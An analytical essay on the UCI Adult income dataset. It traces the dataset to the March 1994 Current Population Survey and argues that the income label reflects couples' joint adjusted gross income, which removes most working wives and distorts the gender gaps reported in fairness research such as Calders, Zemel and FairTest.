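# The UCI Adult Income Dataset as a Test of Gender Pay Fairness, and Its Limits

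## What the Adult data record

The Adult dataset is a table of 48,842 anonymous records of people in the United States. Each row lists one person's age, sex, education, occupation and ten other attributes, followed by a yes-or-no label for whether their income exceeded $50,000 a year. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, donated the table on April 30, 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. Anyone can still download it from the repository's *Adult* (1996) page.

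For about its first decade, Adult was one of many datasets used to test programs that learn to classify things. Then it was adopted by researchers in fair machine learning, who study whether such programs treat groups like men and women equally. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced its earliest use in this field to a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues, who chose it partly because it has columns for sex and race. They counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it by 2021. Men in the table earn more than $50,000 much more often than women, and people have often interpreted that difference as evidence of gender discrimination. Whether that interpretation is justified depends a good deal on where the rows came from.

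### The survey

Becker and Kohavi gave their source only as the "1994 Census database", but the national census takes place every ten years and 1994 was not a census year. Ding and colleagues compared the columns with the Census Bureau's other products and found that the rows match the March 1994 round of the Current Population Survey (CPS). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, March 1994* explains that the Bureau conducts this monthly household survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, mainly to track employment and unemployment.

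*Current Population Survey, March/April 1994 Match File* (2001), another Census Bureau manual from the same round, reports that interviewers received about 71,000 addresses a month and completed interviews at about 57,000 of them. Those 57,000 held some 112,000 people aged 15 or over. The remaining addresses were vacant, had become shops or offices, or had nobody available to interview. Each household took part for four consecutive months and again for the same four months a year later.

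Every March the Bureau adds a supplement with questions on income, work during the past year, noncash benefits such as food stamps, and moves between homes. It also adds about 2,500 Hispanic households to the sample. According to the notes to the data file in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey* (1995), answers about income and employment refer to the preceding calendar year, while age, marital status and similar details refer to the time of the interview. The incomes in Adult are therefore from 1993, and a woman who married in February 1994 is recorded as a wife with income she earned while single.

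When people declined to give their income or did not know it, the Bureau filled the blank with the answer of a respondent with similar demographic and economic traits, a method called hot-deck imputation. Adult has no column that shows which answers were imputed.

### The extraction

Kohavi wanted large tables for testing classifiers, which are programs that learn from labeled examples to sort new cases into categories, and was not interested in pay itself. *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (1996) starts from two standard methods. Naive Bayes treats each column as a separate piece of evidence and combines them, while a decision tree repeatedly splits the data by the values in its columns. Naive Bayes had done surprisingly well in earlier studies, but most of those used small datasets. Kohavi suspected that as the number of examples grew, its accuracy would level off while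 the tree's kept rising, and this happened on Adult and several other large tables. He proposed a hybrid, NBTree, which splits the data as a tree does and then runs Naive Bayes within each branch.

That paper used Adult, one of its largest datasets, for its size and moderate difficulty. The donors' notes, a copy of which survives in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, describe it as a "hard domain with a nice number of records". They list the error rates of sixteen algorithms (a seventeenth crashed). NBTree misclassified 14.10% of the test rows, the C4.5 decision tree 15.54% and Naive Bayes 16.12%. A program that always guessed "$50,000 or less" would misclassify about a quarter. Sex was one of fourteen predictors in these tests.

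Becker drew what he and Kohavi described as "reasonably clean records" from the survey by four conditions:

- The person was older than 16.
- Adjusted gross income was above $100. This is taxable income after certain deductions, as stated on a tax return, and a married couple may file one return between them.
- The survey weight was above 1.
- The person usually worked more than zero hours a week in the weeks they worked during the previous year.

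According to the Census Bureau's manual, records from the extra Hispanic households have a weight of zero in the field that Becker's third condition uses, so that condition evidently removed them. The second condition matters far more for comparisons between the sexes, because it does not test each person's own earnings.

A random two-thirds of the rows (32,561) became the training file, from which a program learns, and the other 16,281 became the test file. Most published counts cover only the training file, including those from the software company YData (2025), which found 21,790 men and 10,771 women. Women make up 33% of these rows, well below their share of American workers at the time.

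### The columns

| Group | Columns | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Person | age, sex, race, native-country | Ages 17 to 90; female or male; five races; 41 places of birth |
| Schooling | education, education-num | Sixteen levels from preschool to doctorate, once in words and once as a number |
| Household | marital-status, relationship | Seven marital states; six positions in the household |
| Work | workclass, occupation, hours-per-week | Eight classes of worker; fourteen broad occupations; weekly hours |
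| Investments | capital-gain, capital-loss | Dollar amounts |
| Survey | fnlwgt | The survey weight |
| Label | income | Above $50,000, or not |

Several of these names are easy to misread. The number in education-num is a rank, not a count of years in school, so a high school graduate has a 9 and a person with a bachelor's degree a 13. "Own-child" in the relationship column marks a person who is the householder's child, typically a young adult still living with parents, not a person who has a child. "Unmarried" is narrower than it sounds. The column's values correspond to a set of survey codes in which the matching entry is "unmarried reference person", someone without a spouse at home who heads a family household, such as a divorced mother living with her son. A single man who lives alone falls under "Not-in-family". The training file has 13,193 husbands and only 1,568 wives, and the income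 condition explains much of this imbalance.

The occupation column is coarse. "Prof-specialty" includes both surgeons and kindergarten teachers, and "Exec-managerial" includes both the head of a bank and the manager of a shoe store. The column's fourteen categories match those the Census Bureau used for a person's job at the time of the interview, which it recorded separately from the longest job of the previous year. If Becker used the job at the time of the interview, as the match suggests, a person who changed occupations in December 1993 appears with the new occupation and an income earned mostly in the old one.

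About 7% of all rows have missing values, all of them in workclass, occupation or native-country. In the training file, 1,836 rows have no workclass, and YData counted 1,843 with no occupation. The difference of seven equals the number of people coded as "Never-worked", though every row was supposed to show hours of work in the previous year. The blanks in workclass probably arose because the Bureau recorded a current class of worker for people who had a job or were looking for one, but for only some of the rest. Many of the blanks must therefore belong to people who worked in 1993 and had stopped by March 1994, such as new retirees, students and parents at home. Deleting incomplete rows, as Kohavi did, leaves 45,222 rows and removes most of these people.

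Capital gains and losses are zero in more than nine rows out of ten.

### The survey weight

The fnlwgt ("final weight") column gives roughly the number of people in the population whom each record represents, and does not describe the person's job or schooling. Weights are needed because the survey uses 57,000 households to represent the whole country, and some kinds of household are more likely than others to be selected or to be home when the interviewer calls. To calculate a weight, the Bureau starts from the probability of selection, adjusts for households that gave no interview, and then scales the result until the weighted sample agrees with independent population figures by state, age, sex, race and Hispanic origin.

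According to the Bureau's manual, the last two digits of the final weight are decimals, so the average of 189,778 in the training file represents about 1,898 people. The smallest weight represents 123 people and the largest 14,847. The 32,561 training rows together represent about 62 million people; without the decimal point, the total would be 6.2 billion, more than lived on Earth in 1994. This reading rests on the field's name and the size of the numbers, because Ding and colleagues could not match fnlwgt exactly to any weight in their copy of the survey, though one came close.

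In an unweighted count, a person who represents 123 Americans counts equally with one who represents 14,847. The percentages that researchers usually quote from Adult are unweighted, so they describe the dataset's rows rather than American workers. Applying fnlwgt would correct only part of this, because the Bureau designed the weights for the full sample and they cannot account for the people whom the four conditions removed. For income, the Bureau recommends a separate March supplement weight, which it prepared for estimates from the supplement's questions. Adult does not include that weight.

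Kohavi knew about the issue. Four years later, he and Terran Lane donated a larger extract from the same survey, UCI's *Census-Income Database* (2000), with notes stating that users must apply the weight when drawing conclusions and must keep it out of their classifiers. The notes to Adult include no such instruction. A program that takes fnlwgt as an input treats a by-product of the sampling as a trait of the person.

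### What a pay analyst would look for

An economist comparing men's and women's pay would first want the dollar amounts, but Adult records only whether a person's income is above $50,000. A man earning $51,000 and a man earning $400,000 get the same label, as do women earning $12,000 and $49,000. Kohavi's test needed only two categories, and the choice of $50,000 as the dividing line strongly affects what the table shows about women.

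Adult gives hours worked per week but not weeks worked per year, although income is a yearly sum. Someone who worked 40 hours a week all year has the same recorded hours as someone who worked 40 hours a week for ten weeks. The survey asked for weeks worked, from 0 to 52, and the number of employers during the year. It classified occupations and industries by three-digit codes, far more finely than Adult's fourteen groups, and recorded the related children under 18 in each family. It also collected hourly or weekly pay and union membership for a quarter of the sample at a time. Becker's extract left all of this out. The later *Census-Income Database* has some of it, including hourly wage, weeks worked, union membership and industry.

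Other useful details are harder to get from any household survey. The CPS records the type of employer but not the firm, so analysts cannot use it to compare a man and a woman who do the same job for the same company. It also lacks exact job titles, job grades and years of experience. Economists often estimate experience from age and schooling, but this overstates it for anyone who spent years out of paid work, and in the 1990s those people were mostly mothers.

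### Terms for comparing men and women

The raw gap is the share of men above the threshold minus the share of women above it, with nothing held constant:

raw gap = P(above | man) − P(above | woman)

If 40 of the 100 men and 22 of the 100 women at a firm earn more than $50,000, the raw gap is 18 percentage points.

A covariate is a recorded characteristic that an analyst holds constant, and the adjusted gap is the gap that remains after comparing men and women who share the same values of the chosen covariates. Suppose the firm has a senior and a junior grade. Among seniors, 60% of men and 50% of women earn above the line. Among juniors the figure is 10% for both. Grade is the covariate here, and the gap is 10 points among seniors and zero among juniors. To get one number the analyst has to average the two:

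adjusted gap = Σ w(x) × [P(above | man, x) − P(above | woman, x)]

where x runs over the grades and w(x) is the weight on each. If 30 of the 100 women are senior, weighting by where the women work gives 3 points. If 60 of the 100 men are senior, weighting by where the men work gives 6. Both are correct adjusted gaps for the same firm, so a published figure means little until one knows which covariates and which weights produced it.

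A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them move together even when neither causes the other. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older. Age is the confounder, and holding it constant by comparing children of the same age should make the connection nearly disappear.

A mediator is a characteristic that sex affects and that in turn affects income. If a school steers girls away from physics, and engineers earn more than receptionists, then part of the effect of sex on income passes through occupation. Holding a mediator constant removes part of the effect that the analyst may be trying to measure. In the firm example, if managers promote men faster than equally good women, grade is a mediator, and the 3 or 6 points do not include that unfairness.

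American employment law also distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of sex, as when a manager offers a woman less than he would offer a man with the same record. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one sex more than the other, such as a warehouse's rule of hiring only people over five feet ten, which excludes most women. Once a plaintiff has shown that effect, the employer has to show that the job requires the height.

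## Whose income the label measures, and who is missing from the sample

The income column has only two values. Becker and Kohavi described the task as predicting whether a person makes over $50,000 a year, and most users have taken this to mean the person's own income. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a catalogue of data used in fairness research, for example, defines the column by whether the respondent's income exceeds $50,000.

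For a married person, though, the label probably refers to the combined income on the couple's tax return. The Census Bureau appears to have recorded that total for only one spouse, usually the husband, and Becker's conditions then removed the other spouse from the table. No single document describes all of this, and some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest.

### Which income field Becker used

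Adult's notes mention adjusted gross income (AGI) only in the condition that it exceed $100, and they do not identify the field that Becker split at $50,000. That information comes from the notes to the larger Census-Income table, which Kohavi donated with Terran Lane in 2000 and which are still on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) page. Lane and Kohavi wrote that they had again divided incomes at $50,000 but had used the survey's "total person income" field instead of AGI, so the new label might behave differently from Adult's.

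Kohavi donated both tables, so his statement is good evidence, even though he made it in passing four years later. The field names also support it. In Lane and Kohavi's list of the survey's internal names, PTOTVAL is total person income and AGI is adjusted gross income. Becker's condition uses AGI.

Total person income is one person's income from all sources. Ding and colleagues also used it for ACSIncome, the successor to Adult that they built from the much larger American Community Survey. Moving from Adult to either of the newer tables therefore changes what "above $50,000" means for married people.

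### How the Census Bureau calculated AGI

The Bureau estimated people's AGI with a tax model instead of asking for it in interviews, according to IPUMS CPS, a University of Minnesota project that republishes the survey's files with documentation. The model simulates people's tax returns from their survey answers and from outside sources such as Internal Revenue Service (IRS) statistics. It also produced the survey's figures for capital gains and losses.

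The U.S. Census Bureau's list of fields for March 1992 includes "Estimated adjusted gross income - Person". "Person" probably identifies the kind of record on which the field appears, rather than meaning that the income is one person's. The list also attaches "Person" to tax filing status, even though a joint return belongs to two people.

*New Methods for Simulating CPS Taxes* (O'Hara, 2004) describes the version of the program that the Bureau used until that year. The Bureau updated the program's tax rates annually but had not revised its method since the early 1980s, so this version must have produced the 1993 figures in Adult. It added an estimate of capital gains to the incomes that people reported in the survey, but it did not subtract the deductions, such as retirement contributions, that make AGI smaller than total income on a real return. For a single worker, the AGI behind Adult's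 label is therefore close to that person's own income from taxable sources before deductions.

A married couple is different because the program worked with tax filing units, each of which is the person or couple that one return covers. Lin (2022), in *Methods and Assumptions of the CPS ASEC Tax Model*, documented the current version, which adds the spouses' incomes together and assumes that every married couple files jointly. The Bureau introduced that version in 2004, so we can't tell from Lin's account how the program treated couples ten years earlier.

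A codebook from the March 1996 survey, hosted by IPUMS CPS, is much closer in time. It has six values for filing status: three kinds of joint return (which differ by whether the spouses are over 65), head of household, single, and nonfiler. It has no value for married people who file separately, so the older program evidently assumed joint returns too. In O'Hara's comparison for 2002, the older program gave a median AGI of $58,085 for joint returns and $19,030 for single returns.

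The assumption that married couples filed jointly was realistic. An IRS paper on tax families noted that the vast majority did, because separate returns saved money only in special circumstances.

### One row for two earners

In a hypothetical couple in 1993, the husband earns $30,000 as a mechanic and the wife earns $25,000 as a clerk, so their joint AGI is $55,000. If the program entered $55,000 on his record and nothing on hers, Adult would show him with an income above $50,000. She would not appear at all, because Adult includes only people with an AGI above $100.

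The table compares this treatment with a label based on each person's own income. "Below" here means $50,000 or less.

| Household | Rows if the label used own income | Rows in Adult if the husband heads the return |
|---|---|---|
| Married; he earns $30,000, she earns $25,000 | Man below, woman below | Man above |
| Same jobs and pay, living together unmarried | Man below, woman below | Man below, woman below |
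| Married; he earns $20,000, she earns $60,000 | Man below, woman above | Man above |
| Married; he is retired on a $10,000 pension, she earns $55,000 | Woman above | None |

In the last household, the husband has an AGI but worked no hours, and the wife worked but has no AGI. Each fails one of Becker's conditions, so neither is in the sample, even though the wife was the only earner.

This treatment can create a gender gap where the threshold would otherwise show none. Suppose a town has 100 couples like the mechanic and the clerk, plus 100 single men and 100 single women who each earn $28,000. Nobody earns more than $50,000, so the raw gap at that threshold is zero when measured by own income. Becker's extraction would yield 200 men, half of them above the threshold, and 100 women, all below it. The raw gap would be 50 percentage points, and women would make up a third of the rows, as they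 do in Adult.

The husbands in the town earn $5,000 more than their wives, but neither label shows this pay gap because both salaries are below $50,000.

### Which spouse's record held the figure

All of this depends on the Bureau having entered the joint figure for only one spouse, which is the least well documented step. IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, the entry for AGI in the survey's 1992 to 2010 files, describes the field as covering all persons, "however value is from tax filing unit head". That could mean that every member's record repeats the head's figure or that only the head's record has one. The 1996 codebook doesn't resolve this. It gives each person an AGI field, in which zero means "none", and links each dependent to the head of the filing unit, but it has no instruction about the head's spouse.

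The row counts in Adult are the best available test of whether both spouses' records held the joint figure. If they had, a working wife would have met the AGI condition as easily as her husband, and the training file would contain thousands of wives. It has 1,568 wives and 13,193 husbands. Similarly, if the head's figure had been copied to the whole family, teenagers with weekend jobs in prosperous homes would appear with incomes above $50,000. Only 67 of the 5,068 people listed as "Own-child" have incomes that high. The evidence from children is weaker, since many of them are adults who would have had their own returns.

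Documents show that Adult's label came from adjusted gross income (AGI) and that AGI in this survey is a simulated figure for a filing unit. The claim that the 1994 file had this figure only on the head's record is an inference, but the counts are hard to explain without it.

The documents do not establish who counted as the head in 1994. O'Hara defined the "tax head" in the 2004 version as the person assumed to file the return. The program identified that person by applying tax rules to the survey's relationship codes. In the version Lin described, the main filer is the survey's reference person, generally someone in whose name the family owns or rents its home. Couples who owned a home together could name either spouse as the reference person. If the 1994 program also used the reference person, and most couples named the husband, the sample would contain many more husbands than wives, as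 Adult does. A rule that always chose the husband would have left almost no wives.

According to IPUMS CPS's *FILESTAT* entry, "head of household" on a tax return is a filing status, mostly for unmarried people who support a child or parent at home, and does not identify the survey's reference person.

### How many wives are missing

Some wives are absent from Adult because they had no paid work, but this explains only part of the shortfall. About six in ten American wives were in the labor force in 1993. At that rate, the 13,193 husbands in the training file would have around 7,900 working wives, over 6,000 more than the 1,568 wives it contains.

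In 1,568 couples, the wife is in the file and the husband is missing for the same reason, but this is much less common than the reverse. Adding back the missing working husbands and wives would raise women's share of the training file from 33% to roughly 43%, much closer to their 46% share of American workers at the time. This estimate is approximate, but it suggests that the AGI condition accounts for most of the shortage of women in Adult.

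The condition also changes which women remain in the sample. About 85% of the women in the training file are not listed as wives, and these women are mostly single, divorced, separated or widowed. Among the men, 61% are husbands. Comparing all men with all women in Adult therefore largely means comparing married men, labeled by the couple's income, with unmarried women, labeled by their own income.

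### A check against incomes in 1993

The labels themselves offer another test. If they referred to a person's own income, husbands should exceed $50,000 much more often than wives, because in 1993 men earned considerably more than women. The training file has these totals:

| Position in household | Rows | Above $50,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 13,193 | 5,918 | 44.9% |
| Wife | 1,568 | 745 | 47.5% |
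| Everyone else | 17,800 | 1,178 | 6.6% |

Wives in Adult are slightly more likely than husbands to be above the $50,000 line. According to the Census Bureau, the median woman who worked full time all year in 1993 earned about $21,700, and the median man about $30,400. If the label measured personal income, nearly half of the wives, including those who worked part time, would have earned more than twice the median for full-time women. The husbands' share would also be implausible, given the median for men.

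The figures are unsurprising if they measure couples' incomes. The Census Bureau put the median income of married-couple families in 1993 at about $43,000, including retired couples. Among couples with at least one person working, it is reasonable for about 45% to have incomes above $50,000, and that share should be about the same whether the surviving record belongs to the husband or the wife.

Wives who headed a return may have been unusually well paid, for example because some couples named the main earner as the reference person. This could explain part of the wives' high share, but not why it exceeded the husbands' in a year when few women earned $50,000.

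The figure people quote for women is that about 11% of those in the training file, or 1,179 of 10,771, are above $50,000. Nearly two-thirds of those 1,179 are wives whose label probably includes a husband's income. Among the remaining women, the share is under 5%. Adult therefore probably overcounts the high-earning women in its sample, but it also leaves out most working wives, some of whom did earn more than $50,000 themselves.

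The simulated returns add some error. For 2002, the older program placed about 32% of returns at $50,000 or more, while the IRS counted about 29%, partly because many people with low incomes file returns that the law does not require. To test the newer program, O'Hara (2005), in *Evaluation of CPS Tax Simulation Using Administrative IRS Data*, linked survey records for 1999 to the same people's actual tax returns. The program assigned the right filing status to 30,704 of the 34,999 returns it expected people to file, or 88%. The errors included 1,413 joint returns that it had classified as something else. Nobody appears to have run the same test on the older program, which uses cruder methods and is unlikely to have done better.

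### Capital gains that depend on the label

Capital gains are profits from selling assets such as shares or houses. The figures for them in Adult are largely artificial because the survey had no question about them. O'Hara explained that the older program took average gains from IRS tables for each band of adjusted gross income and assigned them at random to tax filing units in that band. It assigned too little in gains to people with low incomes and too much to some people with high incomes.

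The training file shows traces of this. In it, 347 people have a capital gain of $15,024, 284 have $7,688, and 246 have $7,298. Real investors would almost never have the same profit to the dollar. All 877 people are labeled above $50,000, as one would expect if the program had looked up the amount from their AGI. Another 159 people have a gain of $99,999, the largest number the survey's field could hold, and they are all labeled above $50,000 too.

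A classifier that uses this column is therefore partly recovering the Bureau's lookup table. The column can also hide part of the gender difference that an analyst wants to measure, because comparing men and women with equal capital gains holds constant a number that the program derived from income, often a couple's income.

### "Husband" and "Wife"

The relationship column shows the sex of 14,761 people, 45% of the training file, because it has separate values for husbands and wives. YData's automated report flags the relationship and sex columns as highly correlated. Some researchers delete the sex column, hoping to keep a model from using sex, but a model trained on Adult can still infer it from the relationship column for these people.

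Two people listed as wives are men, and one listed as a husband is a woman. No American state recognized same-sex marriage in 1994, so these are presumably coding errors. They are too few to affect any percentage.

The separate values for husbands and wives matter more when an analyst holds relationship constant. Apart from those two rows, no man has the value "wife", so the comparison has to discard wives or use a statistical model to estimate what a male "wife" would earn. Merging the two values into "spouse", as the marital-status column already does, solves this problem. But the label for these husbands and wives would still describe a couple's income, often from two salaries.

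### Jobs and incomes from different dates

The Census Bureau's 1992 field list labels both class of worker and major occupation "Current status", which suggests that Adult's workclass and occupation columns describe the job a person held in March 1994. The hours and income are for 1993. One row can therefore combine a man's new job, his hours in his old job and an income that includes his wife's pay. The blanks in the two job columns come largely from the same mismatch.

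Marital status has a similar problem. Tax law uses a couple's status on the last day of the year, but the Bureau's program built its filing units from the family relationships that the survey recorded the following March. For a couple who married in February 1994, it would probably have simulated a joint return for 1993, when both were single. O'Hara's 2005 paper suggested changes in marital status between the two dates as one reason for mismatches with real returns.

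The joint label also makes the occupation column, which is already coarse, less informative about income. A janitor whose wife is a lawyer may appear as a janitor with an income above $50,000, and his row does not record her occupation. Most women in the table are unmarried, and an unmarried woman's label depends on her own job, so occupation is less closely tied to income for husbands than for most of the women.

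### Capped values

The Bureau capped the highest values in several fields to protect people's identities or to fit the space available. In the training file, 43 people are listed as 90 years old, three as 88 and none as 89, so "90" evidently means 90 or older. Weekly hours stop at 99. The 1996 codebook limits AGI to between −$9,999 and $99,999. That cap doesn't affect a label that splits incomes at $50,000, but researchers can't use the original field to compare the highest incomes, because they are all recorded as the same number.

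### How couples report their earnings

Even accurate copying would not remove errors in what people told interviewers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Spouses Report Earnings Differently When Wives Earn More* describes research that compared answers in the March survey with tax records. In the couples where the wife earned more, about 23% of those studied, husbands' reported earnings were 2.9 percentage points too high and wives' were 1.5 points too low. Both errors were larger when one spouse answered for the other.

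The Bureau's example is a husband who earns $30,000 and a wife who earns $40,000. On average, the survey would record $30,870 for him and $39,400 for her, which reduces the difference between them by $1,470 but raises their total by only $270. If couples in 1994 misreported in the same way, the errors would mostly cancel out in Adult's joint figures and matter more in a table of each person's own income. Few people would be close enough to $50,000 for errors of this size to change their label, so misreporting matters much less in Adult than the missing wives.

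## Raw gender gaps in Adult and in models trained on it

About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in Adult are labeled as above $50,000. In the training file the shares are 30.57% and 10.95%, according to *Mitigating salary bias due to gender using Automl fairness*, a tutorial for Esri's ArcGIS mapping software. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) gives 30.4% and 10.9% for the whole table. For married people the label probably refers to the couple's income, so none of these figures is the share of people whose own pay exceeded $50,000.

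The raw gap between men and women in the training file is 19.6 percentage points. The ratio is 0.36, so a woman in the file is a little over a third as likely as a man to have an income above $50,000 a year.

The ratio between men's and women's shares depends on which income label is counted, but the absolute difference does not. Counting people at or below $50,000 gives 69.4% of men and 89.1% of women. The difference is still 19.6 points, but the ratio of the smaller share to the larger becomes 0.78. Anyone who reports a ratio therefore has to choose which label counts as the good outcome, and researchers using Adult nearly always choose "above".

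The ratio is popular because of the four-fifths rule, an American test for adverse impact in hiring, which says a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Adult's ratio of 0.36 is far below 0.8. But the rule applies to applicants whom an employer accepted or rejected, and Adult has no data on job applications.

### Two measures of a model's fairness

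A classifier trained on Adult takes a row without its label and predicts whether the person is above the line. Researchers then compare the predictions for men and women. Write Y = 1 when the label is "above" and Ŷ = 1 when the model predicts "above". Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man)

Equal opportunity looks only at people who really are above the line:

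P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Y = 1)

A stricter measure, equalized odds, also requires that the model wrongly predict "above" at the same rate for men and women below the line.

Suppose a model makes these predictions for 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose labels roughly follow Adult's proportions:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line in the data | 300 | 110 |
| Model predicts "above" | 240 | 66 |
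| Predictions of "above" that are correct | 210 | 55 |

The model predicts "above" for 24.0% of men and 6.6% of women, a demographic parity gap of 17.4 points. It correctly predicts "above" for 210 of the 300 men above the line (70%) and 55 of the 110 women above it (50%), an equal opportunity gap of 20 points.

A model that predicted every label correctly would have no equal opportunity gap. It would still have a demographic parity gap of 19 points, because the labels themselves differ by that much between men and women. When the labels differ by gender, a model can reach demographic parity only by misclassifying some people.

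At the other extreme, a model that predicts "below" for everybody satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and is right about 1,590 of the 2,000 people. It doesn't change anyone's actual income, so 300 men and 110 women are still above the line.

### Describing a gap, auditing a model, claiming discrimination

Researchers use the gender gap in Adult for three purposes and often confuse them. To describe the gap in the data, they compare how often women and men have the high-income label. To audit a model, they compare how often it predicts that label for each group. The result applies only to that model, since another one trained on the same rows may have a gap twice as large or none at all. To claim that employers discriminate in the labor market, researchers need some estimate of what the same women would have earned as men, and Adult records no job offer, raise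 or refusal by any employer.

The three are easy to confuse because people use "bias" for all of them. For example, *Selection rates in census dataset*, from the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, calls a function named selection_rate, which normally measures how often a model gives each group the positive prediction. The example passes in the true labels instead of predictions and plots the fraction of each sex earning over $50,000. The chart describes the rows correctly, but it doesn't measure selection.

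Ding and colleagues introduced Adult's successors to study how algorithms behave. They wrote that social scientists use census data to study inequality in income and employment, and that their own paper made no contribution of that kind.

### From Calders to FairTest

Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy brought Adult into fairness research with *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009). A classifier trained on data with an undesirable dependency, such as one between sex and income, will reproduce it in its predictions. They therefore looked for accurate classifiers whose predictions were statistically independent of a chosen binary attribute, a condition also called demographic parity, and proposed two ways to build one. Because they assumed from the start that the dependency was unwanted, they could address it without explaining why fewer women earn more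 than $50,000.

Kamiran and Calders published a related method, called massaging, the same year. A naive Bayes classifier ranks the women labeled "below" by how likely they are to be above the line. The method then relabels the highest-ranked women as "above" until the same share of women and men are above the line, and trains a new classifier on the edited data. In Adult's training file, that would mean relabeling about 2,100 of the 10,771 women if the men's labels stayed the same. The new classifier would place more women above the line, but women's actual 1993 incomes would be unchanged.

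Adult became popular after Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, used it with 45,222 rows and gender as the sensitive feature. Their method replaces each person's row with a set of probabilities of belonging to a number of "prototypes", which are typical points in the data. The program learns the prototypes by minimizing a weighted sum of three errors:

L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

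L_z adds up, over all prototypes, the difference between the average probability for women and for men. L_x measures how much information about the original row is lost, and L_y measures how badly the prototypes predict income. The A terms are weights that set the trade-off among the three losses. When L_z is near zero, a company that receives only the prototypes can learn almost nothing about sex from them, whatever it then wants to predict.

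On Adult, Zemel and colleagues reported that the method reduced "discrimination" to very low values while keeping fairly high accuracy. The largest difference between the sexes on any prototype was 0.0027. When they reused the prototypes to predict a person's age, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between the sexes shrank by over 97%.

"Discrimination" here means the absolute difference between the average prediction for women and the average prediction for men. Adult's own labels give a value of 0.196, so a model that predicted every label correctly would have the same score, though it would have treated nobody unfairly in the everyday sense. The paper makes a related point in its discussion, where it concedes that the predicted outcome is sometimes truly correlated with group membership, and that removing the whole difference may then be wrong.

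One of its incidental results is consistent with the label measuring joint income. The method could weight each column differently for men and women, and on Adult the weights differed most for "never married". Marriage probably determines whether a row's label includes a second person's income, so it is not surprising that the column's weight differs by sex.

*FairTest* (2015) presents a tool that searches data for unfair patterns instead of building fair classifiers. It grows a decision tree on half of a dataset to find subgroups in which, say, gender and income are most strongly associated, then tests those associations on the other half, correcting for the number of tests. It reports a subgroup only if the association there is stronger than in the larger groups containing it. On Adult, it found 108 candidate groups, 57 of them statistically significant, and reported 10.

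Its report on gender begins with the test half as a whole, 24,421 people, and then names two subgroups:

| Group | Men above | Women above | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test half | 30.0% | 10.8% | 19.2 points | 0.36 |
| Aged 47 or over, education 9 to 11 | 44.2% | 11.9% | 32.3 points | 0.27 |
| Education 12 or higher | 54.2% | 23.6% | 30.6 points | 0.44 |

*FairTest* describes these as the groups where women are most disadvantaged, and calls the exercise "studying discrimination in social datasets". It describes the result for educated women as surprising. The gap in percentage points is much wider among educated people than in the table as a whole, but the relative gap is narrower. An educated woman is 44% as likely as an educated man to be above the line, while women overall are 36% as likely as men.

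The paper also treats the education codes as years of schooling, but they are ranks. The range "9 to 11" covers high school graduates, people with some college, and holders of vocational associate degrees. The joint label probably distorts the results most in the first subgroup, because men aged 47 and over are mostly husbands, while many of the women that age in Adult are divorced or widowed and have only their own income.

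The same paper also tested a film recommender and found that it showed men better-rated films than women. The difference was no longer significant after controlling for how highly rated each person's previously watched films were, and the paper dismissed the apparent bug. It reports no such check for gender and income in Adult.

### Toolkits and the UK demonstration

By 2021 Adult was the standard test case in fairness research. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* screened 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to June 2021 and found Adult in 118. COMPAS, a dataset about predicting whether defendants will reoffend, came second with 81. The survey suggests that people chose Adult because influential early papers had, and that its basic merit is that it comes from real people, has columns for sex and race, and has a different share of positive labels in each group. The gap makes the dataset useful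 because a method for closing gaps can't be tested on data without one. The survey calls the prediction task "contrived" and advises skepticism about claims that experiments on it have real-world significance.

Software toolkits spread the use of Adult further. IBM's AI Fairness 360 includes the dataset, and one of its demonstrations applies the prototype method to it. Fairlearn's *GridSearch with Census Data* trains a set of models on Adult under a demographic parity constraint and compares them. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) presented a newer technique that was also later added to a library. It trains a predictor alongside an adversary, a second model that predicts a person's gender from the predictor's output, and rewards the predictor when the adversary is wrong. On Adult, the technique came very close to equalized odds and lost little accuracy.

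All of these measure a gap between predictions and conclude that a method shrank it, which requires no claim about women's pay. Some catalogues are less precise. Fairness Measures' *Adult Data Set (Census)* lists the table under detecting algorithmic discrimination and describes the task as determining whether a person makes over $50,000, right beside Becker's filter on adjusted gross income.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the UK government, used Adult in a public demonstration about an imagined credit card company that wants to market a premium card to high earners. In *Training a biased model*, CDEI trained a simple model without any correction and plotted its scores, where a higher score means a higher predicted chance of earning over $50,000. Men scored systematically higher than women. When CDEI grouped people by weekly hours, women still scored lower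 than men in every group. Women also generally scored lower than men among people who actually earned over $50,000.

CDEI treated hours as a "legitimate risk factor", so that the company could fairly target fewer women if women worked fewer hours. But it doubted this choice, because hours might reflect social pressure on women to stay home and raise children. If so, hours would be a mediator, and holding them constant would hide part of the problem.

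CDEI also noticed that the model was more accurate for women than for men, and wondered which sex it put at a disadvantage. Women got fewer offers of the card, but the company would also less often push one on a woman who could not afford it. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern with a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, which correctly classified about 85% of all rows and 92.7% of women. This is mostly because always guessing "below" is right for 89% of women in Adult and 69% of men, so a high score for women shows little about how well the model tells high-earning women from the rest.

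It also noted that men outnumber women almost two to one, and it recommended collecting better data in a real project. But more rows from the same extraction would not help, because Becker's income condition seems to have removed most working wives.

### A model that passes while the gap stays

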